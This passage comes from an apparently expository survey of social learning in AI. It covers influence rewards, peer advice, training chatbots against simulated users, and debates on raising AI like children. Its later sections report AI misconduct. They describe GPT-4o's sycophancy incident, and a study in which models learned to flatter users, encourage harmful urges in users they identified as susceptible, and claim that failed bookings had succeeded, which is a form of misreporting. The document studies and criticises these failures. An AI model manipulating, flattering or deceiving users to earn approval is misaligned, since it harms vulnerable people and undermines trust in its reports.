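Here e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is influence, and α and β are weights. The first probability distribution is for what agent j will do, given k's actual move. The second is the average over all the moves k might have made instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are.

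Suppose k moves half the time and otherwise stays still. If j goes north with probability 0.9 when k moves and 0.1 when k stays still, j's average probability of going north is 0.5. The influence of either choice by k is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If j ignores k, j's conditional and average distributions are the same, so the influence is zero.

The researchers used two games in which selfish play hurts everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest, agents that pick too greedily leave too few apples for more to grow. Groups with the influence reward collected more apples in both games. In Cleanup, one influencer moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movement showed another agent that there was an apple outside that agent's view.

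The original version needed access to the other agents' networks to compute their probabilities. In a later version, each agent learned its own model of how the others act and used it to estimate its influence on them, so the agents could train independently.

Influence is related to attunement, and its average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. But it rewards k when its partner reacts to k, whereas attunement requires k to react to its partner. A bully who makes others get out of his way has a lot of influence over them, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating.

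In another experiment, agents could send each other symbols, and the receiver's movements were trained only on the game's reward. A receiver could ignore useless messages, so a sender had to send useful ones to influence it. Across 100 settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers add that this may depend on repeated meetings, since an agent that meets its partner only once loses nothing by lying.

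### Advice among beginners

A group may contain no expert at all. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, tested groups of four agents that all started as beginners. Each agent practised alone in its own copy of the task, but at every step it could ask what the others would do in its place. It then chose among their suggestions and its own, taking agent j's with probability

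P(j) = e^(vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(vₖ/τ)

The value vⱼ is how much the agent trusts peer j, and τ sets how often it still tries advice from less trusted peers. The method combines three ways of setting trust. An agent can judge a suggested action by its own estimate of future reward, keep a record of how well each peer's past advice turned out, or share such a record with the group.

The table compares average reward over training. The first four tasks involve controlling a simulated body, and the last two involve finding a spot on the edge of a room.

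| Task | Agent alone | Peers with learned trust | Peers choosing advice at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,014 | 9,129 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 2,160 | 1,970 |
| Ant | 2,694 | 2,459 | 2,109 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,123 | 2,483 |
| Room, 21 by 21 | 46 | 72 | 68 |
| Room, 27 by 27 | 32 | 58 | 69 |

Derstroff and colleagues say their method came out ahead in three of the four body tasks, but by these averages the lone agent was ahead in two. Choosing advice at random also beat learned trust in three of the six tasks. On a scale that combines the body tasks, a lone agent scored 59.7, random advice 65.0 and learned trust 67.1. So most of the benefit seems to come from trying a wider range of actions, and less from knowing whose advice is good.

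Trust mattered more when a peer was harmful. The researchers added an agent that always advised moving away from the goal. Following this advice brought no immediate penalty, because agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal. The others learned to ignore it and still did better than an agent alone. In a group with a fixed expert and a fixed beginner, the learners favoured the expert until one of them overtook it, and then changed adviser.

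### Conventions that fail with strangers

Agents that learn together can become so used to each other that they fail to coordinate with new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small game. A red agent and a blue agent must go to different green squares, one at the top and one at the bottom. Red might learn to go up and blue down in one training run, while in another they might learn the opposite. Both pairs play perfectly, but if red from the first run is paired with blue from the second, both go up and neither earns anything.

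The usual solution is to train an agent with many partners. It can then learn to go up when its partner goes down, and vice versa. In Jha and colleagues' test, an agent trained this way coped with new partners but failed when the squares moved slightly.

They varied the layout instead, with a single policy playing both roles and the agents and green squares in new positions each time. It scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, where ideal play scores 0.955. A fixed habit such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares may be anywhere, which probably pushes each agent to watch where the other is heading.

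They repeated the comparison in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare onion soup in a cramped kitchen. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps. Agents trained in one kitchen with varied partners scored zero on 100 new kitchens, as did agents trained with E3T, the leading method for a single kitchen. E3T makes one partner act partly at random and trains the other to predict its moves.

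Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. E3T scored highest, but it had trained in those kitchens, while the agent trained on many kitchens had not. That agent beat the agents trained with varied partners and bumped into people least. People also rated it the most adaptable, most enjoyable and least frustrating partner.

Jha and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because it adapted to people even when they played badly. Adapting to a person can therefore conflict with raising the joint score.

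The study compares training in many kitchens with training alongside many partners but doesn't combine the two, which a builder could do. Extra practice in one kitchen improved the agent's play there and made it worse in new ones, so a builder who finishes training in the room where the learner will work should expect it to lose some flexibility.

### Shared activity in mice and agents

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) looked for activity shared by two brains or two artificial networks. Scores and movements don't show what happens inside two agents as they interact.

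Their measure starts with two tables of activity, X and Y, one for each brain, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. A singular value decomposition of XᵀY finds pairs of patterns, one in each brain, that rise and fall together as strongly as possible. The researchers keep a pair only if its correlation is higher than in data with the timing shuffled. The patterns they keep form the shared part of the activity, and the rest is unique to each individual.

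They recorded two types of neuron in a region at the front of the mouse brain. About 30% of the variation in the activity of GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other neurons, was shared between interacting mice, compared with about 5% for glutamatergic neurons, which mostly excite other neurons. They found no significant shared patterns when a divider separated the mice.

They then trained two artificial agents with separate networks. The explorer earned rewards for visiting new squares, and the chaser earned them for colliding with the explorer. The agents developed shared patterns as they learned. Agents with no reward for colliding developed almost none, even when they could see each other, so a shared view wasn't enough to produce them.

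To find out whether the chaser used these patterns, the researchers removed the ten strongest from its network's activity just before it chose each move. The chaser then collided with the explorer less, kept it in view for less time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of other activity at random had no such effect. The researchers couldn't do this in mice, because it is very hard to remove such specific activity from a living brain.

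The experiment shows that the chaser relied on activity that tracked the explorer, so the evidence of sensitivity goes beyond a correlation. It doesn't show that the two agents needed to respond to each other, because the researchers altered only the chaser, and a chaser pursuing a recording of the explorer might show many of the same patterns. A builder could test this by replaying the explorer's movements and comparing the chaser's activity with the explorer's original activity.

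Two partners can be strongly coupled without getting on well. The artificial pair were a pursuer and its target, and in the mice coupling was strongest during aggression, when each animal has to watch the other closely. Zhang and colleagues found shared patterns in three further artificial environments, which included cooperative goals. A follow-up studied cooperation in mice, where pairs had to coordinate within a window that shrank to 0.75 seconds, according to BioTechniques' *When it comes to cooperation, biology and AI share similarities*. In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, the senior author, Weizhe Hong, says that mice and AI agents independently developed similar strategies and neural representations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since studied the question in language models, in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*.

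### Choosing peers, rewards and warning signs

A builder has little reason to start with a large group. In Derstroff and colleagues' experiments, groups of four to ten did slightly better than pairs, but the difference was not significant. The peers' skill probably matters more. In Goal Cycle, learners did better than lone agents even with imperfect experts, but they overtook those experts in only one run in five. With near-perfect experts, they did so in most runs. A group of mixed skill is reasonable if the learner can choose whom to follow.

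Rewards are harder to choose. With separate rewards, a learner has no reason to help unless helping pays. Sharing all rewards gives it a reason, but makes it harder to tell which action earned them. If one of four agents finds coal and all four get a point, three of them get credit for whatever they happened to be doing. Ye and colleagues found that fully shared rewards lowered achievements, and so did paying agents to attack each other. A compromise is

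reward = own + w·partner's

where w is between 0 (separate) and 1 (fully shared). The builder can start with a small w and raise it if the learner never helps. She should then measure fit with a partner whose rewards never counted towards the learner's, because a learner may help only the agent it was paid to help.

Partners should change during training, and some should be held out for testing. A simple check is to train several pairs separately, swap their members and compare the scores. If the original pairs average 20 and the swapped pairs 5, the original pairs have probably developed private conventions. A small gap is less conclusive, because all the pairs may have learned the same convention, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods.

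Agents that ignore each other can still score well. Researchers can detect this by measuring the mutual information between one agent's action or message and the other's next action, but averages can hide brief, important exchanges. In Jaques and colleagues' message experiment, an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and clear coordination appeared only in those steps. To test directly whether agents use each other's messages, researchers can replace one agent's messages with ones from another episode and check whether the other agents' behavior changes.

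Collusion can look like excellent coordination. Two agents rewarded for influence could in principle take turns moving left or right at random while the other copies. This would yield up to one bit of mutual information per step, but the agents would collect no apples. The builder should be suspicious if measures of coordination rise while the task score stays flat. Two agents may also cooperate at the expense of a third, so she should record each agent's reward separately to see who loses when the pair does well.

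## Training chatbots with simulated people

Chatbots normally talk with people, but reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people could easily supply. Researchers therefore have one language model play a person while another learns to talk to it. They give this simulated user a personality, a situation and often a goal or mood that the learner can't see. The learner's replies change the simulated user's state, and the reward is based on that change. Unlike the reward models built from parents' replies, which only scored single utterances, a simulated user also replies to the learner.

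This partly reverses the roles of infant and caregiver, because the simulated user is often the one in distress and the learner has to notice and respond.

### Rewarding a conversation or a reply

Suppose the simulated user is Maya, who has just missed a promotion. She secretly wants someone to recognise how hard she worked, and her mood starts at 40 out of 100. The learner suggests updating her CV, and her mood falls to 30. When it asks about her year, she says she covered for two absent colleagues. It tells her that doing three people's jobs deserved more notice, and her mood rises to 75. Finally, it offers a five-point plan for confronting her manager, which is more than she wanted.

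| Learner's reply | Maya's mood afterwards | Reward from final mood | Reward from current mood | Reward from change in mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests updating her CV | 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Asks about her year | 50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Recognises her extra work | 75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Offers a five-point plan | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

A reward based on her final mood gives the CV advice as much credit as the recognition. Training can still discourage the mistaken advice, but only by comparing many conversations. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs several conversations from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If conversations that open with CV advice tend to end worse, the advice becomes less likely.

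*MICA* (2026) identifies another flaw in rewarding Maya's current mood, which is that the score depends heavily on earlier replies. The five-point plan earns more than the question about her year, although the plan made her feel worse and the question made her feel better. *MICA* instead rewards the change in mood that each reply causes. Rewarding only immediate changes could lead the chatbot to neglect replies that help later. For example, a question may not improve Maya's mood but may still bring out what the next reply needs. The method therefore combines credit for short-term and longer-term effects.

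### Two characters with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 90 social scenarios and 40 characters for language models to play. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, while strangers see nothing. The two characters alternate for up to 20 turns, in which they can speak, gesture or act.

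GPT-4 then scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10. Effects on the relationship and the character's finances run from −5 to 5. Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so a character can only lose points on them. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings of 200 conversations and found that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters on some dimensions, especially goals, finances and relationships.

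Goal completion measures whether a character got what it wanted for itself, so it doesn't measure fit. A buyer who gets the chair for $80 scores well even though the seller wanted more. The relationship score comes closer to measuring fit. None of the seven scores measures repair separately.

SOTOPIA was first a test, and *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) turned GPT-4's ratings into a training signal. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, then tried to work out which utterances deserved the credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o read each finished practice conversation and judged how much each utterance had contributed. The reward was

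r = G·A

where G is the score for the whole conversation and A is the utterance's contribution, from 0 to 1. An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 gets 4. The researchers did this for goals, relationships and knowledge, put the three on a common scale and averaged them. A reward model then learned to predict the result from the conversation so far, because during training the rest of the conversation doesn't exist yet.

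The table shows results on 14 hard scenarios. Human raters scored only three of the models.

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Relationship score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4o's conversations | 6.76 | – | 2.49 |
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 2.41 |
| Same reward for every utterance | 5.61 | – | 1.84 |
| Separate goal reward for each utterance | 7.21 | 5.80 | 2.49 |
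| Separate rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 3.41 |

Giving every utterance the whole conversation's score worked worse than simple copying. Letting GPT-4o see what came after each utterance before judging it helped. Without that, the final model's goal score was only 6.69.

The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in GPT-4o's. The full method beat SOTOPIA-π by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.48 in human ratings. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the goal score by 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.09 in human ratings. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that the gains held with five different judges and five different partners. But those were all language models too, and may favour similar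 responses.

With GPT-4o as its partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role. On all 90 scenarios it scored 8.31, slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and a rival training method (8.41). Yu and colleagues also report that another method, from *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), reached 7.50 on the hard scenarios, but it generates over 640 tokens per utterance on average.

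The rise in the relationship score is the best evidence of fit here, though the scores came only from GPT-4o. The method could also reward dishonesty. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal, and their combined reward leaves out SOTOPIA's score for following social rules.

### Making the simulated user feel better

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot using simulated users' feelings as the reward. They wrote 500 scenarios about troubles such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, played the users, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every chatbot reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's answer. Conversations lasted at most ten turns,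 and the reward for the whole conversation was the final score divided by 100.

The learner was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best version was trained with PPO, the method used in the grammar experiments, and had to write down its thoughts before each reply.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (average final emotion) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Support conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
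| Everyday chat (average final emotion) | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The small model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 on the support test, and lost little of its other abilities. Without the written thoughts, it scored only 61.7. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may be skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because it follows from set steps of reasoning. Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the score cannot be checked against a known correct answer, but they report that it correlates strongly with established measures of empathy and relationship quality.

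They also tried a more demanding user, which was more reserved and accepted the learner's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%. The model trained with this user scored 66.4 on the ordinary test. It did worse even when tested with demanding users, scoring 44.7 against 59.6 for the model trained with easier users. The virtual infant that learned to point also did worse with a caregiver who was strict from the start.

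A user's final emotion measures fit, provided that feeling better is what serves the user. It is much less useful for measuring sensitivity, because a learner could score well by being warm to everybody. During training, the learner gave more praise and more replies that the researchers classed as deep empathy. To measure sensitivity, a builder could give two users the same opening message but have one want comfort and the other a plan. The learner's replies should diverge as the users drop hints. To measure repair, the builder could count how often a user's mood recovers after a reply has lowered it, and compare the result with that of a learner that can't see the user's reaction.

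### Broader tests and more realistic users

Research in 2026 has moved beyond comforting people. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 scenarios, 213 of them kept for testing. The learner may have to support an upset user, build rapport with a stranger, hold a boundary under pressure, or repair trust after its own mistake.

The simulator tracks both the user's negative emotion and the relationship. Each scenario has a realistic target for both. A user whose request the learner must refuse, for example, should end up less frustrated, but needn't be happy about the refusal. When a user moves towards the target, the score on each measure is

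(final value − starting value) / (target value − starting value)

If the user's anger starts at 80, the target is 30 and it ends at 55, the score is (55 − 80)/(30 − 80) = 0.5. The score is negative if the user moves away from the target, down to −1 for a clear breakdown.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 language models, which did well at support and rapport but struggled to hold boundaries. They then trained Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for the user's final state and for how the user's state changed after each reply. Its overall score rose from −22.4 to +22.4, where 100 would mean reaching every target. It also gained 12.4 points on SAGE, the test of emotional support used in RLVER. The overall score combines all four kinds of scenario, so it doesn't show how much repair improved. Because the score depends only on the user's state, a model that gives in during a boundary scenario could do well unless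 the simulator has instructions to penalise this.

Other projects change the reward. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using the same criteria throughout a conversation, because a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance. A reward that adapts to these needs would encourage sensitivity more directly than a final mood score.

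*MIMESIS* (2026) uses more of the information in a simulated user's reaction by turning the user's private thoughts into coaching notes on the learner's replies. The learner still sees only the public conversation.

The realism of its simulated users limits how well a chatbot can learn to deal with people. *TRACER* (2026) therefore trains the simulated user, first by copying real dialogues and then by reinforcement learning. It compares how each simulated conversation unfolds with how a real one does, allowing the two to move at different speeds. Like any artificial caregiver fitted to recordings, the simulated user may still react strangely to unfamiliar behaviour.

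### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

If a learner's reward depends on its partner's approval, flattery may be the easiest way to earn that reward. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

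OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. This explanation is OpenAI's own, and it has published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unclear.

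OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the results from a small user trial were mostly positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. A trial that asks users what they like can miss much the same problems as a reward based on what users like.

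A simulator can penalise a reply that flatters the user by only echoing their anger, if the harm appears before the conversation ends. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) presents a conversation in which the RLVER model endorses a user's hostile view of a conflict. The user becomes angrier, and the emotion score falls to 10. When a newer model recognises the user's creative work and reframes the conflict, the score reaches 98. This is one example, chosen to show the new method at its best.

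### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when harmful replies earn approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to be safe, and had language models play its users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

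| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge to a chatbot therapist | Support for the urge | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A booking tool fails, out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky | Advice that led them to try it | Leave out the risks |
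| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Because most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their profiles and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving the other users suitable advice.

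An example with invented ratings shows why 2% is enough. Suppose most users rate honest advice 7 and encouragement 2, while susceptible users rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. A model that is always honest averages 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 4 = 6.94, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the susceptible users gets the highest average, 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04. That is only 0.10 above the always-honest model, a difference that a developer watching overall satisfaction could easily miss.

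The profiles had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, which might have made them too easy to spot. In a follow-up, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another version, susceptible and other users began with identical information, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

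Like a con artist, this model has high sensitivity and negative fit.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful action have a good experience afterwards. The experiments show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real users.

### Possible remedies

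One proposal is to reward long-term outcomes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results. Delaying the reward would help if users later regret following bad advice, but a user who has become dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with their shorter ones. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term methods improve.

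Another proposal is to have a separate judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder for a judge to recognise as deception. Mixing in ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total.

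Standard tests missed much of the problem. Scores for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after the manipulative training, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the models' scores on these tests but didn't make the therapy chatbot much less harmful. A builder should therefore test a chatbot with the kinds of user it was trained with, and report results for each kind separately.

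A third remedy is to vary the simulated users. Wang and colleagues use many personalities and intentions so that the learner can't succeed by exploiting one shared preference. Praising everyone, for example, should no longer always work. But a learner that can tell its users apart can still learn a different trick for each. Variety protects users only if enough of them withhold approval when the learner flatters or misleads them, and if the learner can't identify the ones who will approve anyway.

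Checks with people can reveal what simulated users and judges miss. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the apparent gain was roughly half as large when people did the rating. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its measurements did not show. The company has since said it will let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good, and will sometimes invite users to test a model earlier. People who read a transcript or try a chatbot briefly can still overlook a slow change in what a user wants. According to experts cited by Fortune (2025), flattery is a problem for the whole industry, and fully solving it would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

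### When the relationship changes the user

All these methods treat the user's wishes as something the model has to discover. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a long relationship with an AI system can change those wishes. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. They expect this to matter more as chatbots remember their users and act for them.

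They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape what a user wants or thinks in a way that brings short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms the user's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and a companion chatbot discouraging its user from deleting it. Training can produce this behavior even if neither the company nor the system intends it.

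Fit is hard to measure when a user's goals change while they use a chatbot. Suppose a lonely man starts using a chatbot to practise conversation because he wants more friends. After six months he prefers the chatbot and has stopped trying to meet people. If fit means giving him what he wants now, the chatbot's score has risen even though it has failed at his original goal.

A builder could record users' aims at the start and measure progress towards them, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The man might have discovered that he likes being alone. Kirk and colleagues recognise that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence. They also ask when a system should challenge a user's immediate wishes for the sake of his later well-being, and how to weigh the comfort of an AI companion against his need for other people.

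Researchers can't answer these questions with RLVER's simulated users, because the conversations end after ten turns and each user's hidden intention is fixed from the start. They could simulate a longer relationship, but they would have to decide in advance how the chatbot changes the user, which is what they need to find out. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for studies of real people using AI in their ordinary lives, with users' psychological responses as a main subject.

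## Whether caregiver-like training would produce good values

Some writers hope that people could teach an AI values as well as skills, as parents do with children. Critics reply that evolution equipped children to respond to good parenting, and that a machine may have nothing similar. Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to flatter and sometimes manipulate them, so skill at reading people doesn't ensure that a learner will treat them well.

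### The argument from parenting

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI's goals fit human ones. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that parents have always faced a version of it.

Gopnik sees two faults in the obvious solution of training a machine to recognise what people want and help them get it. People often want contradictory things, as when she would rather write her column but reads bad news online instead. A truly intelligent system should also be able to change its goals when the world changes. Caregivers cope with both problems by passing on the values of earlier generations and giving children a protected place to experiment and form new ones.

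To turn this into a case for training AI as parents raise children, one has to accept four claims:

1. Raising children poses an alignment problem.
2. Caregivers usually solve it.
3. They solve it largely through how they treat the child.
4. An AI would respond to such treatment much as a child does.

Gopnik's argument is about children. She offers care as a way of thinking about alignment, but doesn't argue that a machine would respond to it as a child does. Caregivers usually succeed with children, but not always. Society can survive the failures partly because one badly raised adult has limited power and other people can restrain him. A company may run the same model in millions of conversations, so a failure in its training would affect them all.

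In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri defends applying lessons about raising children to machines. By nature he means an AI's transistors, network design and learning algorithm, and by nurture its training data and procedure. He argues that nurture matters more than nature once an AI is capable enough. He reasons that few kinds of mind work well, so capable minds tend to become alike. Accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves. Values are built out of concepts, so he expects them to converge too. He imagines octopuses that invent modern AI and expects them to have reasonably human values, because they would first have needed chip factories and a global economy, which depend on cooperation among huge numbers of strangers.

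This is a weak argument for good parenting, because the octopuses had no human parents. If competence alone gave minds good values, upbringing would matter as little as hardware. Viteri answers that machines are so fast that they could destroy people before such pressures made them wise, and that researchers must act as good parents in the meantime. But convergence can't support the case for good parenting during that period, which leaves only the general point that training shapes a model. A civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate very well, and Viteri concedes that he hasn't shown that large-scale cooperation brings human values with it.

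### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, rejected the comparison between AI and children in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries off the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise and takes it to his own ship, where it still works. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky thinks kind parenting likewise depends on machinery inside the child.

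Yudkowsky argues from biology that becoming kind in response to kind parents is more complicated than being kind regardless. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur. He concludes that anyone who can't build a machine that is kind regardless of its upbringing certainly can't build one that good parents would make kind.

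Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with full grammar. Yudkowsky says a machine that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips after a loving childhood. The simulated infants that returned to a comforting caregiver fit his account, since their programmers had built in both the distress and the reward for comfort.

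Part of Yudkowsky's essay is outdated. He asks whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that makes a mistreated AI resentful. A modern language model's responses come from training on text, so it may have responses that no one designed. But a defender of caregiver-like training still has to explain where a suitable response to kindness would come from.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the comments on Viteri's post. He imagined a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same home and loving family as a child, but it learns only chess. Children play together because they want to, which Byrnes attributes to a drive in the brain. He sees no reason to expect a human-like childhood from an AI without such a drive, and a builder who adds one has supplied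 part of the AI's nature.

Viteri replied that he meant something more like GPT-4 and that light shaping would be enough. The model would receive observations, summarise its state, choose actions and learn to predict what it observed next. He expected the model to choose actions that made its surroundings more predictable.

Byrnes answered that ordinary training on prediction doesn't have this effect. In his example, 99.9% of the training texts follow "A" with "B" and ten random characters, and the other 0.1% follow it with a run of Cs. A model that sought predictability would write "C", but a trained model would give "B" a probability of 99.9%, because that is how often "B" comes next. Another commenter added that a system that did seek predictability might break its own sensors. Viteri accepted that his expectation was an empirical claim and might be wrong.

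Byrnes has also tried to work out what the human drives are. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he calls a sketch, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part whose logic the genes specify, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places the innate reactions behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice in the second part. In *Social drives 1*, he splits the rewards from one proposed circuit into four kinds, which he names after sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation.

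In a discussion under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. If he is right, a loving home may not make up for a missing drive. In *Two paths forward*, he calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family is enough to make it safe.

### Where a machine could get the response

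Human writing may already teach a model what it needs to respond to caregiver-like training. To predict stories and letters well, a model must learn how people respond to kindness, insults and trust. Kind treatment might then affect the model because it has learned how a kindly treated person behaves.

Byrnes's comments to Viteri suggest, by analogy, that a model could write a grateful child's lines perfectly without becoming any kinder. A model trained only to predict people would output "I'm hungry" where a person would be hungry. If it had a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore that signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict anyone else.

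An experiment could test whether a model learns from text how to respond to kindness. A builder could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with as little as possible about families, friendship and care, then treat both kindly in further training. If only the first model became more helpful to strangers, it probably learned that response from the text. Filtering the text would be hard, because care appears in almost everything people write.

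The alternative is to build the drives directly. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to transplant human drives into an AI's source code, and *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives examples of the kind of algorithm to look for in the brain. This approach accepts Yudkowsky's point and builds in the drives before starting the caregiver-like training. Builders would have to choose which drives to copy, since Byrnes's list includes pleasure in other people's suffering. Byrnes says he isn't claiming that an AI with the approval reward would solve alignment.

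Built-in drives would make the effect of upbringing easier to test. A builder could give several learners the same drives, raise them differently and see whether the differences lasted.

### An AI that cares for people

Gopnik and Viteri treat the AI as the child, while the forum post *Recreating the caring drive* treats it as the mother. The post dismisses as an obvious error the idea that raising an AI like a child can make it friendly. Its reason for hope is that a mother is more capable than her baby and still works for the baby's good, even in modern cities unlike anything her ancestors knew.

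The post suggests a simulation in which an agent is first rewarded for staying alive. Then a weaker "baby" agent appears, and the first agent, now its "mother", is rewarded only for how long the baby survives. If the mother finds inventive ways to protect the baby, researchers would look inside her network for the mechanism, break parts of it to see what they do, and redirect it towards other babies. Finally, they would rebuild the mechanism from scratch, with people in the baby's place. The post concedes that survival time is a poor measure of care, since a clever enough mother could put the baby in something like cryosleep.

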